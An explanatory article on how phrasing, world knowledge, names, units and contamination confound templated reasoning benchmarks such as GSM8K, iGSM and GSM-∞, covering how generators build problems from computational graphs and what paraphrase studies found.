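# Controlling for phrasing, world knowledge, names and units in templated reasoning benchmarks for language models

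## What is a non-reasoning confound in a benchmark?

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to test what a large language model (a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of text) can do. Each question and its correct answer form an item, and the usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items the model answers correctly. In a reasoning benchmark, the model should have to work out each answer in steps, as in an arithmetic word problem or a logic puzzle.

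A confound is a feature of an item that changes the score but has no part in the ability that the designers want to measure. Examples include clumsy wording and a subject so familiar that the model can answer without calculating. Confounds matter because people mostly care about a benchmark score as support for a claim, such as "this model reasons well about arithmetic". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and asked how well the scores supported such claims, a property that psychologists call construct validity. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence for it.

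### GSM8K and the move to templates

Much of the work on confounds in reasoning benchmarks builds on GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Human writers composed the problems, which take two to eight steps and use only the four basic operations. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a typical item, in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find the total. Half of 48 is 24, so the answer is 48 + 24 = 72.

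Scoring normally checks only the final number, so a model gets full credit for a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning and none for a correct plan with an addition error. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and they gave their models a calculator because arithmetic errors were so common. Bean and colleagues list arithmetic as a possible confounder in GSM8K and suggest letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates.

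When GSM8K appeared, the leading model, GPT-3, had a baseline score of 16%, according to *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's own test on 100 GSM8K items, GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 98% of the time. Scores can't rise much further, partly because the answer key has faults. *KisMATH* (2025) reports a check of 1,000 test items that found 9 ambiguous questions and 11 wrong answers. But some of the remaining errors are real model failures, according to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025).

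GSM8K was designed to avoid problems that share a sentence pattern, but many later benchmarks produce their items from templates. A template is a fixed text with slots for names, objects and numbers, or a set of sentence patterns that puts a problem's structure into words. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example: "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. How many remain?" The template replaces the two names and the two numbers with slots. A generator then draws two different names and two whole numbers, *n* and *k*, with *k* smaller than *n* and both below 100, and an answer program returns *n* − *k*. For example, Maria might have 61 apples and give 17 to Tom, leaving 44. Each problem generated this way is a variant. Variants differ in surface form (their wording, names and numbers) but require the same subtraction.

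### How a confound moves a score

A model can answer this addition problem from memory: "An insect has 6 legs. A spider has 2 more legs than an insect. How many legs does a spider have?" Many texts state that spiders have eight legs, so a model that has learned this fact can answer correctly while ignoring the first two sentences. If it does, the score overstates the model's reasoning.

If "2 more" becomes "3 more", the structure is the same and the addition is no harder, but the correct answer is 9 while the remembered answer is still 8. A model that can add may still answer 8 because of the strong association. The same knowledge raises the score in one variant and lowers it in the other, so a designer cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant.

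Researchers have observed effects in both directions. Strohmaier and colleagues recount that, in older collections of word problems, models still answered 60–80% of items correctly after experimenters deleted the question, because the remaining sentences predictably gave away which calculation would follow. In the other direction, *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed one condition in familiar puzzles. In one original puzzle, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other; in the altered version, they drive in opposite directions and never meet. Scores fell by about 52 points on average across 158 pairs of text problems. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, dropped from 86% to 23%.

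That drop is too large to attribute entirely to memorization. The altered puzzles require different reasoning, and 32 of them have no solution, so they may be harder than the originals. Yan and colleagues also excluded alterations that only changed a number, reasoning that models handle new numbers well. The nine-legged spider is therefore best read as an illustration of the mechanism, and a capable model may well answer it correctly.

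Experiments that look at which wrong answer a model gives show interference more clearly. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests models under altered rules of arithmetic and counts how often their answers are right under the ordinary rules. After seeing worked examples of the new rules, even larger models such as Qwen2.5 32B reverted to ordinary arithmetic more often than chance would explain. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model received a new order of operations but kept using the standard one.

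### Four surface factors

*GSM-Infinite* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents GSM-∞, a word-problem generator whose design rules deal with four confounds: phrasing, world knowledge, names, and units and quantities. The table gives an example of each.

| Factor | Example | How it may raise a score | How it may lower a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing | "South Zoo's Penguin equals 4," where ordinary English has "South Zoo has 4 penguins." | A stock phrase such as "how many altogether" gives away the operation. | An awkward phrase obscures what the number counts. |
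| World knowledge | "A spider has 3 more legs than an insect." | A remembered fact agrees with the answer. | A remembered fact contradicts the answer, as it does here. |
| Names | "Lyon has 200,000 more residents than Paris." | A name from a published problem prompts recall of its solution. | A real name brings in facts that conflict with the problem. |
| Units and quantities | "John and Jack have 30 square centimeters to walk to school." | Small, round numbers make the arithmetic easy. | Mismatched units leave no sound answer, and large numbers invite slips. |

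The walk-to-school problem comes from *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (2024), which used such faults on purpose. In one response, Qwen-Max suggested treating the area as a length of 30 centimeters and continued on that basis. When a generator produces the same fault by accident, the score partly reflects whether the model guesses the intended meaning.

The size of the numbers can affect accuracy even when the units are sound. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a version of GSM8K with the same steps but larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder. A GPT-3 variant fell from 19.7% to 5.0% on this version. Phrasing affects answers well beyond arithmetic. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many studies in which models respond differently to logically equivalent wordings. It also discusses the content effect, in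 which reasoning accuracy changes with the subject matter.

Whether a factor is a confound depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Some GSM8K items require the solver to know how many days are in a week, or that a dozen is twelve. This knowledge is a fair requirement in a test of everyday problem solving, but it is a confound in a test of chaining calculations, since a model could fail the item because it doesn't know a fact. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the necessary knowledge separately in such cases and adjusting the scores.

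### Contamination is a different problem

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Like the world-knowledge confound, it lets a model draw on memory, but the model remembers the item itself rather than a fact about the world. A model can know that spiders have eight legs without having seen the spider problem. No fact about the world would help solve the problem about Natalia's clips, but a model that saw it in training may simply reproduce "72". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization narrowly, as near-exact retrieval of previously seen text, which typically survives only small surface changes.

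Contamination and awkward phrasing need different remedies. Changing the numbers in a question makes a memorized answer useless, but every variant still inherits any awkward wording from its template. Rewording a leaked item fixes the awkwardness but may leave the leaked answer usable. Contamination can also be indirect. Bean and colleagues point out that developers who spend years trying to improve on one popular benchmark will favor techniques that suit it, even if no test item enters the training data.

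### Changing one factor at a time

The basic remedy for confounds is a controlled comparison, in which the experimenter holds the logical structure fixed, varies one surface factor, and compares a model's accuracy on the two versions. Both versions require the same inference, so a reliable difference in accuracy suggests that the changed factor caused it.

The spider problem shows that this takes some care. Going from "2 more" to "3 more" changes a number and also turns a true statement into a false one. To separate the two effects, one can write the same pair of problems about an invented animal, say a "dorvit". No stored fact says how many legs a dorvit has, so any difference between its two versions reflects the number alone. If accuracy on the spider falls with the change to "3 more" and accuracy on the dorvit does not, the conflict with knowledge is the likely cause. (The made-up word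 could itself cause difficulty, but it appears in both dorvit versions and so cannot explain a difference between them.)

Comparisons between separate benchmarks lack this protection. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) generate new problems for 44 algorithmic tasks, each with so many possible instances that a model is very unlikely to have seen the one it receives. They report that models scoring above 90% on static benchmarks like GSM8K reach only about 50% on "equivalent dynamically generated tasks", and conclude that the older scores overestimate reasoning ability.

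The trouble lies in the word "equivalent". The accompanying chart sets static benchmarks against BeyondBench's Hard Suite, which consists of puzzles such as Sudoku, Boolean satisfiability and the Tower of Hanoi, and BeyondBench deliberately contains no word problems. A GSM8K item takes at most eight steps. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks, a size that the benchmark includes, takes 255 moves. The gap between the two scores therefore mixes at least two quantities:

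(familiar GSM8K − new puzzles) = (familiar GSM8K − new GSM8K-style items) + (new GSM8K-style items − new puzzles)

Each term is a model's accuracy on that set. The first difference on the right is the effect of familiarity, and the second is the effect of switching to another kind of task. The comparison in BeyondBench gives only their sum.

BeyondBench's results suggest that the second difference can be large. GPT-5 without tools scored 88% on the Easy Suite and 50% on the Hard Suite. With tools, it scored 97% and 72%. All the problems in both suites are newly generated, so familiarity with particular items cannot explain gaps this large. GSM8K may still be contaminated, but the fall from 90% to 50% does not measure that contamination.

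Cheng and colleagues come much closer to measuring the familiarity term directly. They generated variants of each original problem that keep the computation but change the values, names or wording, then tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on both versions. On GSM8K, average accuracy was 0.35 points higher on the variants. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, average accuracy fell from 84.46% on the originals to 70.25% on the variants, and every model did worse.

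The drop in accuracy on AIME could also have occurred because the new values made the problems harder. To check this, Cheng and colleagues put equally difficult but less widely circulated problems through the same process, and accuracy stayed essentially the same. Familiarity is therefore the most plausible explanation for the drop. It also fits the GSM8K result, since a model that can solve a problem anyway gains little from having seen it. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of each surface change, because values, names and wording could all vary together.

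A seemingly minor change to a benchmark item can introduce a second change. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) replaced names and numbers in 100 GSM8K items and attributed the lower scores to weak reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that the new numbers tended to be larger than the originals, which also changed the arithmetic load. They retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for differences in item difficulty, and only 8 showed a statistically significant change.

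## How does a program generate word problems from a template?

A template with slots for names and numbers, like the one about Alice's apples, can produce thousands of problems, but they all need the same subtraction. To vary the calculation as well, a program has to create a problem's structure before its words. The structure is usually a computational graph, a diagram whose nodes are quantities and whose arrows run from each quantity to those calculated from it. If tomatoes cost 1 dollar and eggs cost twice as much, the graph has a node for each price, with arrows to the egg price from the tomato price and the constant 2.

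With such a generator, a researcher can produce as many problems of a given length as the experiment needs. Human-written collections are more limited. In *GSM-∞*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted only 26 problems in the GSM8K test set that need exactly eight operations, which is too few for a reliable measurement.

In outline, the program does the following:

1. It draws a random graph. The arrows may not form a loop, because a quantity in a loop would depend on itself.
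2. It chooses one node as the query, the quantity that the question will ask for.
3. It follows the arrows backward from the query to find every quantity that the answer depends on, and lists these so that each comes after its inputs. Mathematicians call this a topological order.
4. It counts the operations along this list. The total is the operation count, or op, which serves as the measure of difficulty.
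5. It turns each node and its incoming arrows into a sentence, except for certain totals that the solver has to infer.
6. It shuffles the sentences and adds the question.

Working through the list from step 3 also produces the correct answer, so nobody has to write an answer key by hand.

### iGSM, the forerunner

GSM-∞ builds on an earlier generator, iGSM. Ye, Xu and colleagues built iGSM for *Physics of Language Models* (2024) to find out whether a small language model can learn to reason about word problems or only memorizes solution patterns. They could not answer this with a model already trained on much of the internet, so they trained models from scratch on only generated problems.

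iGSM takes its vocabulary from four hierarchies. In one, ecosystems contain creatures, creatures contain organs, and organs contain cells, with about 100 names at each level. For each problem, the program picks a few names from neighboring levels and links some of them. Each link is an instance parameter, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh, and gets its own sentence. An abstract parameter is a total that follows from the hierarchy, such as the number of organs in each manatee. No sentence defines it, so the solver has to recognize which of the things mentioned are organs and add them up.

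Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give a small iGSM problem that shows both kinds. Its sentences are stiff ("The number of each Manatee's Ileum equals 18"), but in plainer English they amount to this:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea. (The ileum is a part of the intestine, and real manatees have one.)
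- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The solver must find how many organs a salt marsh has, and the number of walruses is not needed. The solver starts with the 18 ilea, which give 18 + 3 = 21 manatees per marsh and therefore 21 salivary glands per manatee. Each manatee has 18 + 21 = 39 organs, so the marsh has 21 × 39 = 819 organs.

The official answer, however, is 14. iGSM does all its arithmetic modulo 23, so it keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Thus 39 becomes 16, and 21 × 16 = 336 becomes 14. This keeps the numbers small, which makes a model's errors less likely to be slips in multiplication. It also makes the answers easier to guess, because a product is zero whenever one of its factors is zero, so zeros spread through a calculation. Puduppully and colleagues found that a program that always answers 0 would be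 right about 15% of the time. Guessing among 23 equally likely answers would succeed about 4% of the time.

Ye and colleagues define the operation count precisely. If a quantity has *t* incoming arrows, including arrows from constants, it contributes

op = max(1, *t* − 1)

and the op of the problem is the sum over all the quantities needed for the answer. Adding two numbers is one operation, adding three is two, and simply stating or copying a value counts as one. In the manatee problem the five needed quantities have one or two incoming arrows each, so op = 5.

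To hit a chosen op exactly, iGSM departs slightly from the outline above. It builds the needed part of the graph first, working backward from the query, and then adds the irrelevant quantities. Ye and colleagues calculate that their harder problems, at 21 operations, have at least 90 trillion distinct solution patterns, even without counting differences in numbers, names, sentence order and irrelevant quantities. They divided the patterns between training and testing, so that no test problem shared its pattern with a training problem. A small model trained this way reached 99% accuracy on new problems of the lengths it had trained on, so it could not have been simply recalling whole solutions.

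Because the program keeps the graph, it can check a model's intermediate steps as well as the final number. Puduppully and colleagues did this with small models trained on problems of up to 15 operations. On problems as long as those in training, correct answers almost always came with valid steps. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid solution, which scoring by the final number alone would count as a success. More than half of these invalid solutions had no errors in format or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

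### What GSM-∞ changed

Ye and colleagues designed iGSM for models that would train on it, so it was a poor test for other models. Even GPT-4 could not reliably solve the medium-difficulty problems after seeing worked examples. Zhou and colleagues wanted problems that existing models could attempt without special training, so they rewrote the sentences, used ordinary arithmetic with numbers of at most three digits in the needed steps, and added a way to generate implicit subtraction and division. They also control the op more simply than iGSM does: the program sets it roughly through the number of variables, then filters the results for problems with the exact count.

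*GSM-∞*, Infini-AI-Lab's project page, distinguishes between explicit operations, which the text names with phrases such as "3 more than" or "twice as many", and implicit ones, which the solver has to infer from the situation. For example, if Mary earns 20 dollars in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, she earns 45 dollars that day, although the text never says to add the two amounts.

A problem's variables determine which implicit operations it can contain. A two-entity variable connects two things, such as an animal and a place in "adult eagles in Bundle Ranch". The solver can add several such variables to infer a total. A three-entity variable adds an attribute, as in "newborn children per adult eagle in Bundle Ranch". If the ranch has 4 adult eagles with an average of 2 newborn children each, the solver can multiply to infer that it has 8 newborn eagles. GSM-∞ calls a problem set "Medium"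 if its variables have at most two entities and "Hard" if they have up to three.

### A Medium problem, solved

Zhou and colleagues print one Medium problem in full. It has four sentences, and the task is to find the total number of adult animals in Bundle Ranch. The table lists shortened versions of the sentences in their original order.

| Sentence | Value | Needed for the answer? |
|---|---|---|
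| Owls in Bundle Ranch = 2 × eagles in Bundle Ranch | 6 | Yes |
| Eagles in Hamilton Farm = all adult animals in Bundle Ranch − eagles in Bundle Ranch | 6 | No |
| Owls in Hamilton Farm = 4 × owls in Bundle Ranch | 24 | No |
| Eagles in Bundle Ranch = 3 | 3 | Yes |

The solver has to begin with the last sentence, which gives 3 eagles. The first sentence then gives 2 × 3 = 6 owls, and the total is 3 + 6 = 9. Both sentences about Hamilton Farm are irrelevant. The first of them refers to the total that the question asks for, so a solver who starts there can't use it without first working out the answer.

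Getting from "3 eagles and 6 owls" to "9 adult animals" requires an implicit addition, which assumes that the ranch has no other adult animals. A real ranch might also have horses that nobody mentioned, and then the problem would have no definite answer. To remove this ambiguity, the prompt includes an instruction to assume that animals not mentioned do not exist. Without that instruction, a model could reasonably decline to give a total, and the scoring program would still mark it wrong.

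Zhou and colleagues label this problem op = 5, but the iGSM formula gives only 3, one each for the eagles, the owls and the total. The label fits a simpler rule that counts every incoming arrow: one for the eagles, two for the owls (from the eagles and the constant 2) and two for the total. The rule also matches the label on the paper's Hard example. A "five-operation" problem in GSM-∞ may therefore be shorter than one in iGSM, and accuracy at a given op is not comparable between the two benchmarks.

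### Forward and reverse problems

The eagle problem is a forward problem, in which the solver works from particular quantities to a total. iGSM generates only this kind, so its implicit operations are limited to addition and multiplication. GSM8K problems also involve implicit subtraction and division. To produce those operations, GSM-∞ builds a forward problem and calculates all its values. It then hides one of the starting values, gives a later one instead, and makes the hidden value the answer.

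For example, the program could delete the sentence about the 3 eagles and state that Bundle Ranch has 9 adult animals in total. The question would then be how many of them are eagles. If there are *x* eagles, there are 2*x* owls, so 3*x* = 9 and *x* = 3.

With three-entity variables, this procedure can produce problems with more than one answer. Suppose a ranch has *x* eagles, the average number of newborn children per eagle is 7 − *x*, and there are 12 newborn eagles altogether. Then *x*(7 − *x*) = 12, so *x* can be 3 or 4. The generator makes such cases less likely by choosing an unknown that enters late in the calculation, so that fewer later quantities depend on it and can be multiplied together. If a quadratic or higher-order equation still appears, the generator discards the problem and draws another.

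### The wording rules and the three templates

Once the graph is ready, a template puts it into words. Zhou and colleagues followed three rules when they wrote the templates.

The first rule is that variable names should read naturally. iGSM uses possessives, which are easy for a program to chain but soon become hard to read. GSM-∞ replaces "South Zoo's Penguin" with "Penguin in South Zoo", and "South Zoo's Adult Penguin's Average Number of Newborn Children" with "Average Number of Newborn Children per Adult Penguin in South Zoo". Zhou and colleagues found these forms by trial and error. They are clearer, but the sentences still contain ungrammatical phrases like "the number of adult owl".

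The second rule is that variables must share units. Because the graph is random, a sentence may set any quantity equal to any other. For example, it may set a number of penguins equal to an average number of children per penguin, so the templates have to treat both as plain numbers in a common unit.

The third rule excludes the names of specific real places, people and festivals, so that a model's knowledge of them cannot interfere.

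There are three templates. Each has the same three roles to fill, as these examples show.

| Role | Children–animal–zoo | Teachers–school–district | Awards–movies–festival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Bundle Ranch | Oakbridge City | Taylor Movie Festival |
| Things in that place | Adult eagles | Public high schools | Solemn period dramas |
| Attribute of each thing | Newborn children | Teachers | Awards |

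The eagle problem can be reworded to be about schools without changing its graph or numbers. If Oakbridge City has 3 public high schools and twice as many private middle schools, it has 9 schools. The Medium and Hard sets mix all three templates. Zhou and colleagues report that the templates gave similar scores in a check with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Zhou and colleagues generated the problems without using language models. This makes the problems cheap to produce and avoids wording that might suit the model that wrote it. The wording is less varied, though, because the program has only a few of the many ways a human writer could express "twice as many".

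### Irrelevant sentences

The two Hamilton Farm sentences are an example of what Zhou and colleagues call noise. To test how models handle long texts, they add far more of it, until a problem reaches 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The added quantities must not change the answer, so arrows may run from the needed quantities to the noise but never the reverse. Because most of the new arrows start at needed quantities, the irrelevant sentences keep mentioning the same animals and places as the relevant ones.

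This design addresses a weakness of earlier long-text benchmarks, whose padding was often easy to recognize. In one such test, Llama 3.1 70B answered every question correctly from a text of about 8,000 tokens. A version that read only passages picked out by a search tool, at most about 2,000 tokens at a time, still scored 98.4%. The test therefore measured search more than reasoning over a long text. With the noise in GSM-∞, the search tool could not separate the necessary passages from the rest, and the model did much better when it read the whole text.

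The noise also breaks the benchmark's ban on real places, since some irrelevant sentences in the released 64,000-token Hard problems name the Aleutian Trench and the Mediterranean Sea. This probably does little harm, because no model has a remembered figure for the animals that the problems place there. The generator also doesn't check the values of irrelevant quantities, which is a more serious problem. Zhou and colleagues noticed that odd values sometimes confused the models, so some of the loss of accuracy on long problems may come from these values and not from length.

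### The Symbolic subset

The third set, Symbolic, has no story. Its sentences assign values to numbered variables, as in "assign V873548 = 6". In the published example, two other variables copy this value. A fourth variable is 1 more than one of those copies, and a fifth copies the fourth. The question is which variables equal 7, and the answer is the fourth and fifth.

Zhou and colleagues first asked for the value of a single variable, as in the other sets. Strong models could follow very long chains of such assignments, but they wrote out so many steps that they reached the output limit, which was about 4,000 tokens for many models. Their accuracy then dropped suddenly for a reason unrelated to their reasoning ability. Zhou and colleagues then asked for every variable with a given value. This made problems with fewer operations harder, so models failed before they reached the output limit.

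The Symbolic and Medium sets contain different kinds of questions, so the gap between their scores does not measure the effect of the story alone.

### Results from early 2025

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 models on problems without added noise. They scored each model by the area under its curve of accuracy against number of operations, starting at two operations and stopping when accuracy fell below 5%. Accuracy is in percent, so a score of 1,000 roughly equals 100% accuracy over a range of ten operation counts. The table shows five of the models.

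| Model | Average score over the three sets | Operation count at which accuracy on Hard first fell below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8,535 | 100 |
| o3-mini | 6,932 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 2,096 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 618 | 6 |

The models that write out long reasoning before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were far ahead. On the Medium and Hard problems, accuracy fell along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near 100% at first, drops steeply and then levels off near zero. A simple version is

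accuracy(*n*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *m*)))

where *n* is the operation count, *m* is the count at which accuracy reaches 50%, and *k* sets how steep the drop is. For three models of very different strength on forward Medium problems, a sigmoid accounted for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy.

If every step carried the same independent risk of error, one would expect a different shape. A model that got each step right 99% of the time would fall to about 90% accuracy after 10 steps and 37% after 100, with no flat stretch at the start. Infini-AI-Lab describes the decline as exponential in general but sigmoid when the problems have a realistic setting.

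The flat stretch can make the effect of wording hard to measure. On short problems, a strong model may score close to 100% with either of two templates, even if one is harder to understand. A difference is more likely to appear at operation counts near the middle of the curve, where a little extra difficulty can change many answers.

Reverse problems were usually harder than forward ones. On Medium, 17 of 18 models did better on forward problems, and the average gap across all 18 was about 600 points. On Hard, the average gap was only about 150 points, and five models, including DeepSeek-R1, did better on reverse problems. DeepSeek-R1's two scores on Medium were almost equal. The operation count does not capture everything that makes a problem difficult, since a reverse problem may require setting up an equation, while a forward problem needs only a sequence of calculations.

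Noise sharply lowered the scores of the ten models that Zhou and colleagues tested with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of them on long problems, had an average score of 2,842 without noise, 1,182 at 8,000 tokens and 813 at 32,000.

Zhou and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, but the models they tested date from early 2025 or before. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable, so the operation counts in the table don't show the limits of current models.

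In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) used GSM-∞ to test a new memory mechanism in two small models, with 1.4 and 2 billion parameters. They trained both models on GSM-∞ problems, cleared most of the problem text from the models' immediate memory before the answer, and allowed no written reasoning. With the new mechanism, the larger model solved 81% of problems with six operations and 39% of those with eight, compared with 74% and 35% without it. These scores measure different abilities from DeepSeek-R1's, because DeepSeek-R1 could read the whole problem and reason at length.

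## Does unnatural phrasing make a problem harder?

A template-based generator builds sentences by joining names for quantities with phrases for operations. It doesn't check whether the result sounds natural, so the text is awkward in predictable ways.

One kind of unnatural phrasing is the nested possessive. "South Zoo's Adult Penguin's Average Number of Newborn Children" is hard to follow because it seems to describe one particular penguin and doesn't make clear whether the average covers several penguins or several years. GSM-∞ replaces it with "Average Number of Newborn Children per Adult Penguin in South Zoo", which puts the quantity first, then uses "per" to show what to divide by and "in" to give the location.

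Other oddities remained after this repair. Plurals are missing because the program inserts singular nouns unchanged. The program also has one main sentence pattern. All twelve sentences of the published Hard problem have the form "The [quantity] equals [expression]", and one of them adds three quantities, two of which are the same.

Zhou and colleagues arrived at the new names by trial and error and report no accuracy figures for the two forms. Their comparison of the three templates used only the new style of name. Comparing GSM-∞ with iGSM would not isolate the effect of wording either, since the two also differ in their arithmetic. The evidence that wording matters comes from other experiments.

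### One problem, many solve rates

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the designers of GSM-∞, made an early measurement in *Paraphrase and Solve*. GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrased GSM8K problems and then attempted each version 40 times, with some randomness in its answers. The solve rate of a wording is the share of attempts that were correct. For one problem, it rose from 5% to 100% after a paraphrase.

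About 11.7% of paraphrases raised the solve rate by more than 25 percentage points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25. With 40 attempts per version, chance alone would produce shifts that large in at most about 3% of cases, so most of these shifts came from the wording.

The gains and losses partly cancel in an overall score. On 300 GSM8K problems, taking the most common of 40 answers gave 76.3% accuracy with the original wording and 72.2% with a single paraphrase. Spreading the 40 attempts over eight paraphrases gave 79.3%. Good wordings had more influence on the vote because their answers tended to agree on the correct one, while the answers to bad wordings were more scattered.

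To express how much a model depends on wording, *Paraphrase and Solve* proposes the Variance of Variations:

VOV = average over problems *p* of Var(*X*(*p*))

where *X*(*p*) is the solve rate of problem *p* across its different wordings. For example, a problem with solve rates of 60%, 80% and 100% in three wordings has a standard deviation of about 16 points. That was roughly GPT-3.5's value on GSM8K (16.2), and GPT-4's was 9.7. On harder mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-4's value was 21.3, higher than GPT-3.5's. A stronger model can therefore look steady on easy problems and still depend on wording where it is less sure of the answer.

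These models are now several generations old, and the paraphrases came from a model without a systematic check that they kept the meaning.

### New wording, same numbers

*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) tested 34 newer models on 130 fairly difficult contest problems. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each problem four times, changing the story, names, phrasing and letter for the unknown but keeping the numbers and the answer. The researchers then checked the 520 variants by hand.

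Small models lost the most. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B fell 11.5 points, from 75.4% to 63.8%. The two Claude models each fell 3.3 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2 points. GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, which is equivalent to getting one more of the 130 original problems wrong.

Even a drop this small may include errors in the variants. In one original problem, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same whether Denali took on 4*x* more dogs or *x* of Nate's dogs moved to Denali. This gives

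(16 + 4*x*)/12 = (16 + *x*)/(12 − *x*), so *x* = 5.

In the rewritten version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies must be the same whether she acquires 4*y* more first editions or he gives her *y* of his signed copies. But a signed copy is not necessarily a first edition. Taken literally, Alice still has 16 first editions after Bob's gift, so

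(16 + 4*y*)/12 = 16/(12 − *y*), and *y* = 8.

The answer key still gives 5. A model that reads the new text carefully could lose the point.

Thomas and Thomas (2026) show in *FormInv* that such faults can be common. They restated each of 103 theorems in several ways and audited 15 restatements that changed a logical connective such as "if and only if", and seven were wrong. To find such errors with little effort, they flag any rewording that at least six of nine models fail after passing the original. They also applied the method, with four models, to MathCheck, a benchmark of rewritten mathematics problems. They found four faulty paraphrases in 129 groups, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

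### Simpler grammar

If awkward sentences cause errors, simplifying the sentences should fix some of those errors. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested this with five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and three other collections of word problems.

They first scored the grammatical complexity of each question with a measure based on Dependency Locality Theory, a psychological account of why some sentences are hard to process. The score rises when a sentence introduces more nouns, verbs and numbers, when more of them separate two grammatically linked words, and when a reader must wait longer for an expected word. For all five models, the GSM8K questions they missed had higher average scores than those they answered correctly. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average was 29.0 for missed questions and 23.9 for correctly answered ones.

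This correlation is weak evidence about grammar. One of the score's three terms is the plain count of nouns, verbs and numbers, so the score depends on length, although Williamson and colleagues call it independent of length. The other two terms are ratios, so the count almost certainly makes up most of a score in the twenties. Long problems therefore score high even when their grammar is simple, and they often need more calculation too.

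The rewriting experiment is more direct. For each question the model missed, the researchers found one with similar grammar that it had answered correctly, then had Llama 3 8B rewrite the missed question to match. One problem has a dragon whose flames reach 1,000 feet and a hero who can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far with a magic gemstone. How far outside the flames can she stand and still hit the dragon? The model answered 1,200 feet, the length of the throw, when given the original version, and the correct 200 feet when given the simpler one.

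After rewriting, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84.5% to 88.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 24.0% to 35.7% for Granite 7B. But Williamson and colleagues rewrote only the questions that the models had missed, so the scores could not fall. If rewording all the questions changed 8 in 100 answers from wrong to right and another 8 from right to wrong, the true effect would be zero, but this method would show a gain of 8 points. Such a bias is plausible because the 2024 paraphrases hurt about as often as they helped. The experiment shows that different wording can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but not that simpler grammar was the reason.

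### New stories, same calculation

In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared two degrees of rewording on the same 100 GSM8K problems. A plain paraphrase keeps the story, while a "semantic" variant changes its facts but keeps the numbers and the intended calculation. For example, a spreading plague may become a spreading rumor. Human reviewers checked the variants, and the researchers tested 12 models in 14 configurations, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 at two levels of reasoning effort.

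Plain paraphrases lowered accuracy by 1.17 points on average. Thirteen of the 14 configurations did slightly worse, but none of the drops was statistically significant. The new stories lowered accuracy by 2.29 points, with a significant drop in 11 configurations.

Singh and colleagues give more prominence to a larger figure for the new stories, 4.02 points, which comes from a filtered set of variants. They gave the variants to three other models and discarded many of those that all three solved. This raised the share of variants that at least one of the three had missed from 16% (111 of 685) to 37% (111 of 300). The filter therefore made the variants harder as a group, but they did not filter the original problems this way, so 2.29 points is the fairer estimate of the effect of wording.

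Even that figure includes some extra reasoning. In one version of a shopping problem, the buyer has $11 left from $1,100, while in another the buyer has 1% left, which the solver must first convert into $11. Singh and colleagues found that models often lost track of a condition after an added conversion like this.

### Three causes of failure

A model can fail a reworded problem because it misreads an ambiguous sentence, because it loses track of which value belongs to which object, or because the phrasing differs from the wording in its training data. Telling these causes apart often requires evidence beyond the final answer.

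| Cause | Sign of it | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sentence | Wrong answers agree on a second reasonable reading | Add a sentence that settles the meaning and change nothing else |
| Value attached to the wrong object | The written steps contain a correct number in the wrong place | Replace long, similar names with short, distinct ones |
| Unfamiliar wording | The model applies the wrong method to a clear problem | First show the model solved examples in the same wording |

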